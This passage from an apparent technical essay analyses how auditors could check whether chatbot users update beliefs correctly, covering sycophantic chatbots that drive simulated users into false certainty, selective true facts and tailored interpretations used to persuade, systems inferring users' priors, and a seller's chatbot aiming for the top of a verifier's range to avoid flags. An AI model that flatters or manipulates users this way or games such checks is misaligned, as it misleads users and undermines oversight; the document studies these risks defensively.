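Here too the researchers set the prior, and the listeners were models, so the results can't show whether any rule or starting belief matches a real juror's. Human participants only checked another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, and their judgements agreed closely with those ratings. That suggests models might estimate how a typical reader weighs evidence, which would give an auditor a population likelihood to go with the population prior. Researchers could test models as sources of priors by having them predict people's starting ratings and measuring how much of the remaining 77% the predictions explain.

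### What a group guarantee covers

A population prior can support a guarantee that holds for at least a given share of people. Suppose an auditor surveys one sample of users before a conversation and a sample of different users afterwards. Before the conversation, 90% of users assign a claim a probability of 20%, and 10% assign it 80%. Afterwards, 90% assign it 50%, and 10% assign it 94%. These results match Bayesian updating with a likelihood ratio of 4.

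But the pattern could also arise if the chatbot flattered some sceptics up to 94% and talked every believer down to 50%, in which case a fifth of users would have moved wrongly. The share can't be larger, because 90% of users began at 20% and 90% ended at 50%, so at least 80% did both. The auditor can therefore guarantee that at least 80% of users moved correctly, provided everyone gives the message the same likelihood ratio. If sceptics and believers were equally common, there might be no overlap between the users who began at 20% and those who ended at 50%, and the auditor could guarantee nothing from the same surveys.

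Measuring the same people before and after gives a stronger guarantee. If 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen users end within five points of their prescribed posteriors, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least about 94% of similar users would do so. The auditor still needs a prior and a likelihood ratio for each person in the sample, but not for later users.

The remaining 6% could all be believers, who make up 10% of users, so a system could mislead three-fifths of believers and still meet the guarantee. An auditor could require the guarantee to hold within each group, but to apply it to a particular user, the auditor would have to know which group the user is in, and so roughly what their prior was.

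The population prior also has to come from similar users. People who ask a chatbot about a supplement are probably keener on it than the public is. If a quarter of them are believers, their correct average posterior is 61%, and an auditor who expected 54% from a survey of the public would blame the chatbot for a difference that existed before anyone used it. If the auditor knows people's choices but not their beliefs, many population priors may fit those choices, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

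However high the share of users who update correctly, it cannot establish whether the user in a particular conversation did. Even if 99% of users update correctly, a user whose credence has gone from 20% to 94% may be in the other 1%, and a population prior is least accurate for people with unusual priors.

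## When the influencing system changes how evidence is read

Methods for measuring a likelihood treat it as a fixed fact about a person, which an auditor can ask for or infer. That works when the evidence is a ball drawn from an urn, because the urn doesn't affect how people interpret the ball's color. A chatbot can explain to people what the evidence means, choose which evidence they see, and infer their initial beliefs from their choices. An auditor who measures a user's likelihood may therefore be measuring one that the chatbot has already shaped.

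### Supplying the interpretation

Economists usually model persuasion as the supply of new information. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) instead study a persuader who offers a way of interpreting data the audience already has. Such an interpretation amounts to a likelihood. In their model, people start with a default interpretation and switch to the persuader's if, given their prior, it makes the data at least as probable as the default does.

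In one example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor considers every success rate equally likely. If one rate governs all five start-ups, the next has a 57% chance of success. A persuader suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which raises the chance to 80%. The investor adopts this story because it gives the record a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under a single fixed rate, even though the rate in the example never changed. The persuader has an advantage over an honest adviser because the persuader can fit the story to data they have already seen.

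Aina and Schneider find that people most often rely on the best-fitting account, which gives this rule of adoption some support. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that people don't think up new readings and don't discount a story because its source is biased. They report that their main results hold in weaker form when people are more sceptical.

### How far an interpretation can move someone

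Let p be the prior, q the belief the persuader wants to produce, and a the probability that the persuader's reading gives the data if the claim is true. The reading's fit is the overall probability it gives the data. By Bayes' rule,

q = p × a / fit

Since a can't exceed 1, the fit can't exceed p/q, so a reading that raises belief further has to fit worse. If the person's default reading gives the data probability d, the persuader's must have a fit of at least d, and therefore

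q ≤ p / d

Suppose a user starts out 30% confident that a supplement works, and their default reading gives the data a probability of 0.4. By reinterpreting the data, a chatbot can raise that confidence to at most 0.3/0.4, or 75%. It does this by claiming that the data were certain to appear if the supplement works and had a one-in-seven chance of appearing if it doesn't, which keeps the probability of the data at 0.4 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/7). An interpretation that raised confidence to 90% would give the data a probability of at most 0.33, so the user would reject it because it explains the data less well than their default reading.

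The same reasoning limits how far belief in the opposite claim can rise, but here the limit is 0.7/0.4, which is more than 1 and so has no effect. The chatbot could therefore use the same data to move this user's belief in the original claim to anywhere from 0% to 75%.

| Probability of the data under the user's own reading | Highest belief from a prior of 30% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 38% |
| 60% | 50% |
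| 40% | 75% |
| 30% or less | 100% |

Most real data belong in the last row, because detailed data are improbable under almost any reading. If a user has logged ten nights as good or bad, and thinks of each as a coin toss, their exact record had a probability of 1 in 1,024. The formula then sets no limit. The user still has some protection because some readings are too odd to take seriously, but the formula ignores this by assuming that people will consider any reading. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough data that are open to interpretation let the persuader reach any belief that the clear-cut data don't rule out. Enough clear-cut data leave the persuader powerless.

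The limit also assumes that the persuader can't change the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that any belief becomes possible if people also let the persuader propose the prior. A chatbot is trying to propose the prior when it begins by saying that most supplements of this type work.

A persuader doesn't need to see the data first. Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies one who offers interpretations in advance. Suppose the user thinks they have a 50% chance of sleeping better in the first week, whether or not the supplement works. The chatbot tells them that some supplements act at once and that others make sleep worse before it gets better. Under the first story, better sleep is certain if the supplement works and has a 36% chance if it doesn't. Under the second, the same figures apply to worse sleep. Whichever happens, one of the stories gives it a probability of 55%, higher than the user's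 own 50%, so the user adopts that story and their belief that the supplement works rises from 30% to about 55%.

### Measuring the likelihood before or after the explanation

Asking for the likelihoods before the conversation would catch this kind of persuasion. Suppose the user with the 75% ceiling first thought the data had a 60% chance of appearing if the supplement works and a 31% chance if it doesn't. Updating on those likelihoods would bring them to 45%, so a final belief of 75% is 30 points too high. An auditor who asks only afterwards would get the chatbot's figures, 100% and one in seven, and conclude that 75% is exactly right.

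But the earlier measurement also counts good explanations as manipulation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention patients who can't interpret a medical test without a doctor. Such a patient may begin with a likelihood ratio of 1, because they don't know what the number means, and rightly end up worried. An auditor who uses the patient's original likelihood would conclude that the doctor manipulated them. The later measurement has the opposite problem, since it counts manipulation as teaching. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to know which reading of the data is correct, and questioning the patient can't establish that.

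### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A chatbot can also mislead people without changing their likelihoods, by choosing its messages in a way they don't expect. Sycophantic chatbots do this when they agree with whatever the user seems to think.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates a user who talks with a chatbot for 100 rounds about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. She starts out 50% confident that the claim is true. In each round she voices an opinion for or against it, picking each side with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which points towards the truth 60% of the time, and replies with one. An impartial chatbot picks between them at random. A sycophantic chatbot gives the reply that will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make up a fact.

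The user applies Bayes' rule without error and believes that the chatbot is impartial. She therefore treats every reply as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the side it supports, and becomes more than 99% confident in one side once it has twelve more replies than the other.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven rates of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and half the time when all of them were. When every reply is sycophantic, the replies carry no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever side she happened to lean towards early on. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled some users, but significantly fewer.

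### No false claims, and warned users

The simulation also tests two remedies. One is a chatbot that never makes a false claim but picks the true fact that best suits the user. It misled fewer users, but still significantly more than the impartial chatbot did, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%. This is because an impartial chatbot supports the false view 40% of the time when the user states it, while a chatbot that can choose between two true facts supports it unless both favor the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The second chatbot therefore supports the false view 64% of the time, so the user hears more support for the falsehood than for the truth even though every fact is accurate.

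The other remedy is to warn users. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but not how often it picks them that way. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely and learns the rate during the conversation. She was misled far less often than the naive user. When the rate was between 10% and 50%, though, she was still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped believing it.

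Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either. Spirals were rarer than among naive users but still significantly more common than the baseline at every sycophancy rate of 20% or more. Warned users were also easier to mislead with selected truths than with fabrications, perhaps because selection leaves weaker statistical evidence.

Warned users are at less risk than these results suggest. Evidence that favours a falsehood by 99 to 1 can turn up at most one time in 99, so someone with accurate expectations who starts at 50% becomes 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. The warned user's expectations are accurate on average over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so the same limit applies to her on average over those rates. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, 1% would still be millions of people.

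### Why these users pass

When asked for her likelihoods before any round, the naive user gives 60% and 40%. Multiplying her odds by 1.5 gives exactly her next belief. She passes the four-step check in all 100 rounds, including those in which she becomes certain of something false.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a form of sycophancy that is even harder to detect, in which a chatbot produces evidence as though the user's stated guess were true. Batista and Griffiths prove that each user grows more confident, but users on average get no closer to the truth.

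The supplement example shows how hard this is to detect. A user who gives a supplement a 30% chance of working expects an honest chatbot to cite a trial 49% of the time if it works and 9% of the time if it doesn't. She tells the chatbot "I think it works" 30% of the time and "I doubt it" the other 70%, and the chatbot cites a trial 49% of the time after the first statement and 9% of the time after the second. So she hears about a trial 0.3 × 49% + 0.7 × 9% = 21% of the time, exactly as often as she expected. Bayes plausibility therefore holds, and so does the equality between movement and uncertainty reduction. But the citations don't depend on whether the supplement works, so only 30% of the supplements she rates at 70% after hearing about a trial actually work. An auditor can discover this only by finding out which supplements work.

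### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. The chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds, and the groups differed in how it chose those sequences.

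| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the model's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group's chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

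Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has good reason to be more confident if the sequence is a random example of the rule. Even numbers up to 100 form 125,000 possible triples, and only 48 of them go up by two, so 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as probable under the guessed rule as under "any three even numbers". But a chatbot that always picks a triple to fit the guess would be equally likely to offer 8-10-12 under either rule, so the correct ratio is 1. None of the chatbot's examples is false, since they all obey the real rule.

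The most striking comparison, between the default chatbot and random sequences, was not planned in advance. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted participants' guesses and sequences that contradicted them was small enough to be due to chance. Dropout may also have distorted the confidence figures, because 16.1% of the random-sequence group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. Participants reported how confident they were, but not how they thought the chatbot chose its sequences. The results match what misled Bayesians would do, but don't show that participants reasoned this way. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake, and people may hold on to political or medical beliefs differently.

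### Learning the prior from choices

A system can also find out what people believed before it spoke to them. Li and Lin (2025), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, give a procedure for a sender who knows what people want but not what they believe. The sender guesses a prior, then designs a message that would leave someone with that prior indifferent between two actions. The person's choice shows whether their real prior is above or below the guess. The sender then halves the remaining range and repeats.

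Suppose people buy a supplement if they think it is at least 50% likely to work, and don't buy without further information, so their prior is somewhere below 50%. If it is really 30%, the search goes like this:

| Guessed prior | Likelihood ratio that takes the guess to 50% | Where the real user ends | Buys? | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 56% | Yes | 25–50% |
| 37.5% | 1.67 | 42% | No | 25–37.5% |
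| 31.3% | 2.2 | 49% | No | 25–31.3% |
| 28.1% | 2.56 | 52% | Yes | 28.1–31.3% |

Three more steps narrow the range to less than half a point. With more than two states, the sender estimates the ratio between the probabilities of one pair of states at a time. Some attempts don't produce the informative message, so the sender repeats each step until one does. The sender doesn't have to observe whether any supplement worked. Li and Lin prove that the total loss from not knowing the prior grows only with the logarithm of the number of interactions, and that no procedure can do better in general.

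That paper assumes a new person each time, all with the same prior, which matches the real frequencies. A sequel, Li and Lin's *Learning to Design Information* (2025), instead studies one long-term user whose prior may be wrong. Its main example is a language-model platform that charges by the token, has its own estimate of whether it can handle a request, and always prefers the user to continue. The user might act deceptively to mislead the platform about their prior. The algorithm therefore waits a fixed number of rounds before it uses what the user did, so a user who cares less about the distant future than about today has little to gain from deception.

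The same approach may work for likelihoods. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a sender who knows the prior but has to learn from repeated choices what private information the other person receives.

A verifier is in a weaker position than these senders. It typically gets one answer on a slider, which may be off by 5 points or pulled towards 50%. The system observes many choices that matter to the user, and it picks each message to reveal as much as possible. Users have no reason to hedge, because they don't know anyone is measuring them. A verifier could run the same search, but only by sending the user persuasive messages, which is the activity it is supposed to check.

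The procedure has limits for the system too. It needs repeated decisions of the same kind, because the first probe already changes a user's belief about any one claim. It also requires people to know the sender's policy for choosing messages and believe that the sender follows it, but chatbots don't announce such a policy. Without that, the system can learn only how strong a message has to be before the user acts. The sender studied by Pan and colleagues needs only this threshold.

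### What identification would settle

An auditor who somehow learned the naive user's exact prior and likelihood could confirm that she applied Bayes' rule perfectly. But to judge whether she understood the evidence correctly, the auditor would also need to know how the chatbot chose its replies, and to judge whether it treated her fairly, why it chose them that way. These are facts about the chatbot, so measuring her beliefs more accurately can't reveal them.

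One reply is to have the verifier use the system's actual message policy instead of the user's beliefs about how messages arise. This policy is the probability that the system sends each message in each state of the world. The prescribed posterior is then what the user would believe if they knew how the chatbot picks its replies. This is attractive because a verifier can run a chatbot thousands of times with different prompts, which it can't do with a person.

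It also catches cases that the original check passes. A seller's chatbot that always cites a trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its citations shouldn't change anyone's belief, and the verifier can conclude this without knowing their priors. The same is true of a chatbot that agrees with everything. When the user voices the false view, the truthful sycophant finds a supporting fact 84% of the time if that view is true and 64% of the time if it isn't, so each supporting reply should have a ratio of about 1.3, not 1.5. A reply that contradicts her should have a ratio of 2.25 against the view, because the chatbot must have found no supporting fact. After 20 supporting replies and 8 contradicting ones, the naive user is 99% sure of the false view, while someone who knew the chatbot's policy would give it 26%.

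Failing this check would count against the system more than the user, who had no way of knowing the system's policy. In principle, people could learn the policy from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models a receiver who estimates the sender's policy from past messages, but that receiver learns the truth after every round, which few supplement users ever do. Even experience and disclosure together may not be enough. When Kovach and colleagues told people an assistant's success rates, the information hardly changed how they updated, and participants showed little sign of learning about the assistant over the rounds.

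Actual policies are also hard to determine, because nobody can observe what the chatbot would have written if the supplement didn't work. If the chatbot answers from documents it looks up, the verifier could swap in studies with the opposite results and compare the replies. Sycophancy is easier to test, because the verifier only has to change the opinion in the user's prompt and see whether the evidence in the reply changes too. If the model learned the claim in training, neither substitution gives the missing probability, and the verifier would have to use a range of values.

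Influence may be unfair even when the policy behind it is known exactly. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would also pass this check, because she knows the prosecutor's policy, yet half of the defendants she convicts are innocent.

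## Guarantees over a set of priors and likelihoods

A verifier who can't learn a user's exact prior or likelihood ratio may still be able to rule out some values. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for every combination of the remaining priors and ratios, so the prescribed posterior is partially identified, meaning the data narrow it to a range. If the user's final belief lies outside that range, no remaining combination yields it under Bayes' rule.

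### How uncertainty multiplies

Take a verifier who knows that a user's prior was between 20% and 40%, and that the likelihood ratio of the chatbot's message was between 2 and 6. Prior odds then run from 0.25 to 0.67, which gives

lowest posterior odds = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 33%

highest posterior odds = 0.67 × 6 = 4, or 80%

Every belief in between is also possible, so the verifier can't flag a user who ended at 70%.

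The highest prior odds are 2.67 times the lowest, and the highest likelihood ratio is 3 times the lowest. The highest posterior odds are therefore 2.67 × 3 = 8 times the lowest. To flag a belief of 70%, the verifier would have to show that the likelihood ratio was below 3.5 or that the prior was below 28%.

The range of possible beliefs widens as a conversation gets longer. If the verifier knows the likelihood ratio of each of ten messages to within a factor of 1.2, it knows the combined ratio only to within a factor of about 6. With a factor of 3 per message, the combined factor is about 59,000, and the range covers almost every belief. Estimating a single range for the evidence in the whole conversation will usually give a narrower result than multiplying the per-message ranges, because errors on separate messages are unlikely to all point the same way.

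Knowing how priors and likelihood ratios are related can also narrow the range. Users who already think well of supplements may have read the trials the chatbot cites, in which case the citations should move them less. If evidence showed that a user's prior odds times their likelihood ratio never exceeded 2, the top of the range would fall from 80% to 67%, and a belief of 70% would be above it.

### Huber's contamination class

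An interval treats every prior inside it alike. The statistician Peter Huber proposed starting from a best guess and allowing for the chance that it is partly wrong. His contamination class contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

The number ε is the amount of contamination. The "other prior" is unrestricted, so it can give the claim any probability from 0% to 100%. With a base prior of 30% and 10% contamination, the resulting prior lies between 27% and 37%.

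Let p be the base prior, and let a and b be the probabilities of the message if the claim is true and if it is false. When the message favours the claim or counts against it, the extremes are

highest posterior = [(1 − ε)pa + εa] / [(1 − ε)(pa + (1 − p)b) + εa]

lowest posterior = (1 − ε)pa / [(1 − ε)(pa + (1 − p)b) + εb]

If the message is 80% likely when the supplement works and 20% likely when it doesn't, the base prior gives a posterior of 0.24/0.38, or 63%. Across the set of priors, the posterior ranges from 0.216/0.362, or 59.7%, to 0.296/0.422, or 70.1%. A user's final belief of 70% is just inside this range, and 75% is outside it.

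This range assumes that the verifier knows the likelihoods exactly. If the ratio could be anything from 3 to 5 instead of exactly 4, the range widens to 53–75%. Someone also has to choose ε, and 10% is only a convention unless the verifier has checked how often such guesses are wrong.

### A certificate

These calculations can support a certificate, a short record that another auditor could check:

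1. Before the conversation, the verifier writes down the likelihood ratios they consider possible, a rule for turning the user's reported prior into a range, and an allowance for errors in the final report.
2. The user reports a belief before the conversation and another one after it.
3. The verifier calculates the range of prescribed posteriors.
4. The certificate gives the range, the user's final report, and the verdict, "inside" or "outside".

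Suppose the verifier allows an error of 5 points in each report and a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4. A user who reports 30% has a prior between 25% and 35%, so the prescribed posterior is between 40% and 68%. If the user then reports 70%, their real belief could be as low as 65%, so the verdict is "inside". If they report 80%, their real belief is at least 75%, so the verdict is "outside".

"Inside" means at least one permitted prior and ratio would make the change correct. The user may have had a different prior and ratio, and the message may have been misleading. The verdict is also less informative when the range is wide, so the certificate has to include the range. If the range is 33–80%, a chatbot could move a user to 80% when they should have ended at 33%, without triggering a flag. A seller who knew the range could aim for the top of it every time. Each user's change would pass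 the check, and only the pattern across many users would look suspicious.

"Outside" means that no permitted prior and likelihood ratio fit the user's reports. The user may have departed from Bayes' rule, but the sets may also have been too narrow, or the reports may have been off by more than 5 points. A user could also fall outside because the chatbot gave a good explanation of the evidence, much as a doctor might explain a medical test.

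The verifier can limit false alarms by building the sets to cover most users. If the prior set contains the user's real prior 95% of the time, and the ratio set contains the real ratio 95% of the time, both are right at least 90% of the time. At most 10% of users who follow Bayes' rule and report accurately should then fall outside the range the sets allow. In a million conversations, that could still mean 100,000 false alarms, so a single flag is weak evidence. But if 25% of users fall outside the range, errors in the sets can explain at most 10 of those 25 percentage points.

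A guarantee proved in advance is harder to establish because it must hold for every prior and ratio in the sets. The specification discussed earlier requires every user to end within five points of the prescribed posterior. This can be guaranteed only if the range of posteriors is at most 10 points wide, because no final belief is within five points of both ends of a wider range. Huber's range in the example is 10.5 points wide, so 10% contamination of the prior rules out the guarantee even when the verifier knows the likelihoods exactly.

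### Narrowing the sets

All the methods for measuring priors and likelihoods can narrow these sets, but by very different amounts. The last column of the table shows the highest possible odds or ratio divided by the lowest, so 1 would mean the value is known exactly.

| What the verifier knows | Remaining range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The user is either a sceptic or a believer | Prior of 20% or 80% | 16 |
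| The user reported a prior of 30%, accurate to 5 points | Prior of 25–35% | 1.6 |
| The user reported likelihoods of 49% and 9%, each accurate to 5 points | Ratio of 3.1–13.5 | 4.3 |
| The user has at least half trust in a source with stated chances of 80% and 20% | Ratio of 1.9–4 | 2.2 |

Asking the user for both the prior and the likelihoods gives posteriors from 51% to 88%, a range only a little narrower than in the first example. Most of the width comes from the likelihoods. Replacing the likelihood questions with a source whose reliability the verifier can state narrows the range to 38–68%, but few conversations involve such a source.

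People's forecasts of their own final beliefs can replace both sets. Someone who expected to end between 20% and 70% but ended at 85% has gone outside their own range. A population prior gives a set that covers a chosen share of users, but gives little information about where in that set a particular user falls.

Comparing a plain reply with a flattering one works better still, because the prior cancels. If a user starts with the same belief about two supplements and ends at 45% after the plain reply and 70% after the flattering one, the odds are 2.9 times as high after the flattering reply. The verifier needs only one set, covering how much more the flattering reply could justifiably raise the odds. If the largest factor in that set is 1.5, the difference is too large to justify, whatever the user's prior was.

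### When close models give opposite answers

The certificate assumes that a small set of priors and likelihoods produces a small range of posteriors. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves that this assumption can fail. For continuous quantities, an arbitrarily small change to a model can produce almost any posterior. The paper measures the size of the change by total variation, among other distances. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event.

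In one of their examples, someone wants to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 after seeing a single value near 0.5. A parameter θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, determines whether the quantity tends to be high or low. Under the first model, the estimated average stays at about one half after the observation. The second model differs only inside a tiny window around 0.5, where values are about a billionth as likely as under the first model unless θ is at least 0.999. Seeing a value inside the window is then almost proof that θ is at least 0.999, so the estimated average jumps to nearly 1. Under a third model, built the same way, the estimate drops to nearly 0.

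Before the observation, all three models predict an average of about one half, and narrowing the window brings the models arbitrarily close together. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because we can cut windows around all the observations.

Bayes' rule is more stable when there are few possible outcomes. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. If the other coins are fair, the chance that this is the coin that always lands heads is about 91%. If the others actually land tails 51% of the time, the chance is about 93%, so a small mistake about the coins produces a small mistake in the answer.

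A chatbot's reply is closer to the continuous case, because any particular reply is so improbable. Suppose Huber's 10% contamination applies to the user's whole model, including how the chatbot writes. The "other" model can then make any particular reply certain. In every row, the base prior is 30% and the reply has a likelihood ratio of 4 under the base model.

| Probability of the message if the claim is true / false | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
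|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 49% | 71% |
| 8% / 2% | 16% | 91% |
| 0.8% / 0.2% | 2% | 99% |

If the verifier treats the message as an exact string of several hundred words, the message's probability is far below the one in the last row, and the range is effectively 0–100%. Contamination well below 10% would have the same effect.

### Measuring closeness by ratios

One reply is that total variation is the wrong measure of distance between models. The difference between a probability of one in a million and zero is tiny in total variation, but Bayes' rule depends on ratios, and the ratio between these two is infinite. In *Comments on "When Bayesian Inference Shatters"?*, a forum discussion of the result, one commenter proposes measuring distance by the largest absolute log ratio of the two models' probabilities.

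Under this measure, close models give close posteriors. If two models' probabilities for every combination of claim and message differ by at most a factor of k, their posterior odds differ by at most a factor of k². With k = 1.1, the odds change by at most 21%, so a posterior of 63% can become anything from 59% to 67%. The bound holds no matter how rare the message is.

Owhadi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different example. They bound the probability that a quantity exceeds three quarters, and choose the numbers so that the highest possible value before any data is 50%. They then require every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. The highest possible posterior is

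1 / (1 + 1/α²)

which is 80% when α is 2 and 99% when α is 10. When α is 1, the bound stays at 50%, but then every model considers the data equally likely and nobody can learn anything. They conclude that learning and robustness pull against each other. If the factor applies to each data point separately, the error compounds. Ten data points with a factor of only 1.1 each raise the bound to 87%.

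So a certificate that limits the likelihood ratio itself avoids brittleness, but the verifier needs grounds for those limits. From a sample of 10,000 conversations, the verifier can estimate how often a chatbot cites a trial, but can't usefully estimate the probability of one exact reply. The verifier therefore has to group replies into a few common categories, which fits the suggestion by Owhadi and colleagues that coarse models may be safer than detailed ones. However, the choice of categories affects the ratio.

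Several people in the forum discussion also objected that nobody would choose the extreme priors without first seeing the data. One imagined praying for a miracle, generating a million random digits, and then building a prior under which exactly those digits make God's existence probable. Owhadi and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and they answer that the worst prior in a set always depends on the data, so anyone who rejects their result for this reason must also reject the established practice of checking conclusions against a set of priors.

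Their answer succeeds against a verifier who includes every nearby model. Fixing that set in advance doesn't help the verifier, because the set already contains a damaging model for every possible reply. But no real user believes that a chatbot would write one particular paragraph only if a supplement worked. Leaving such models out seems reasonable if the verifier uses a rule stated before the conversation, such as a limit on ratios.

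Owhadi and colleagues also discuss asking how often two priors would lead to different conclusions if the data were random. A model with a tiny window gives a different result from its neighbour only when an observation lands in that window, which is rare. This measure is less useful for a guarantee against a chatbot that chooses its words, since its replies aren't random draws from a fixed source.

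### When evidence widens the range

Observing evidence can widen the range of probabilities that a set of priors and likelihoods gives, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Statisticians call this effect dilation, and Owhadi and colleagues regard brittleness as an extreme case of it.

Suppose a verifier knows that a user's prior that a supplement works is exactly 30%, but not whether the user trusts the chatbot recommending it. As in the polarization example, an honest chatbot praises the supplement 80% of the time if it works and 20% if it doesn't, and a seller's chatbot does the reverse. The user could be sure the chatbot is one kind or the other, or anywhere in between, so the user's likelihood ratio for praise could be anything from 1/4 to 4.

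| | Lowest prescribed belief | Highest prescribed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 30% | 30% |
| After praise | 10% | 63% |
| After criticism | 10% | 63% |

The verifier had an exact figure before the reply and has a range of 53 percentage points afterwards, whichever reply the chatbot sends. Bayes plausibility still holds, because the posteriors under each view average 30%. The range widens because different views give the top value after different replies.

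A verifier can therefore know in advance that a conversation will weaken the check, and can remedy this by looking at the user's responses to more than one reply. A user who goes to 63% after the chatbot praises a supplement must trust the chatbot, so they should fall to 10% when it criticises a similar one. If they go to 63% both times, no single view of the chatbot explains both responses, although each would pass the check on its own.

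### Which priors to update

The certificate updates every prior in the set. Economists who study people with several priors disagree about whether all of them should be updated. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) describes an investor, Kate, who consults three experts about the economy.

| Expert | Grows | Stays constant | Shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 |
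| 2 | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 |

Unemployment then rises, which rules out growth. Under full Bayesian updating, Kate applies Bayes' rule to each expert's forecast, so the chance that the economy is shrinking could be anything from 20% to 64%. Under maximum likelihood updating, she keeps only the third expert, who gave the news the highest probability, so the chance is exactly 64%. Kovach objects that full Bayesian updating gives full credit to an expert who predicted badly, while maximum likelihood updating discards the second expert, who gave the news a probability of 10/12, almost as high as the third expert's 11/12.

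His own proposal, partial Bayesian updating, keeps every prior that assigned the news at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability any prior assigned it. A fraction of 0 gives full updating, and a fraction of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating.

The choice of updating rule can change the verdict. With priors from 20% to 40% and a message that is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, full updating gives posteriors of 50–73%. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the 40% prior and gives 73%. Partial updating with a fraction of 0.85 keeps priors of 29% and above and gives 62–73%. A final belief of 55% is consistent with full updating but not with the other two rules.

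Discarding priors also makes the order of evidence matter, which Kovach relates to psychologists' finding that early information can have a disproportionate influence. If a favourable message is followed by an equally strong unfavourable one, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the 40% prior after the first message, and the second brings the belief back to 40%. If the unfavourable message comes first, the rule keeps only the 20% prior and ends at 20%. Full updating gives 20–40% in either order.

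Full updating is the better rule for the certificate. The set describes what the verifier doesn't know about one user, and the chatbot's message is no evidence about that user's prior unless the chatbot chose the message to suit it. Maximum likelihood updating would assume that a user who received good news had expected it. The choice of rule matters more if the user really holds several priors at once, as Kate does. Two users with the same set could then follow different defensible rules and reach different beliefs, and the verifier would have to allow for both.

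### Persuaders who plan for the worst prior

Economists have also studied senders who, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, don't know what the other person believes. Alexei Parakhonyak and Anton Sobolev point out that a plan like the prosecutor's can fail in every state of the world if the sender slightly overestimates how ready the person is to act.

Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who judges each plan by the prior that would be worst for it. She finds that the sender hedges, and that a plan with only two messages can be optimal. Hedging can require stronger evidence. For example, if people buy a supplement when they are at least 50% sure it works, a seller who knows buyers' prior is 30% needs a likelihood ratio of 2.3. A seller who knows only that the prior is between 20% and 40% needs a ratio of 4 to be sure of a sale. The uncertainty reduces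 the share of ineffective supplements the seller can recommend from 43% to 25%.

Users have some protection when a seller doesn't know their prior, but they lose it once a system can infer the prior from their choices. The protection may be small. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (Iyer, Xu and Zu, 2023) studies a platform that advises people, such as ride-hailing drivers, who may have some old information about demand. When that information is old enough, a simple, robust plan earns the platform nearly as much as the best plan would if the drivers knew nothing of the past.

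The sender may also be unsure what else the person will hear. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes Dworczak and Pavan (2022) as studying this case, in which everyone starts from the same prior but people may receive background signals that the sender can't see. A verifier has the same difficulty when a user reads about a supplement elsewhere during a conversation.

### Priors that fit a population's choices

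Rosenthal's own paper derives the set of priors from data instead of assuming it. For example, a prosecutor doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, but knows that the court convicts 40% of all defendants and that the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The set includes every prior that could have produced this conviction rate, given some information the judge might have received.

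The averaging that bounded the bail judge's prior earlier gives

lowest prior = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0% = 20%

highest prior = 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%

The prosecutor does best by planning for a prior of 20%. She recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. If the prior really is 20%, the court convicts 40% of defendants, as before, and if it is higher, the court convicts more. If she planned for 30% instead, she would recommend conviction for three sevenths of the innocent defendants. With a real prior of 20%, her recommendation would then leave the judge only 37% sure of guilt, and the court would convict nobody.

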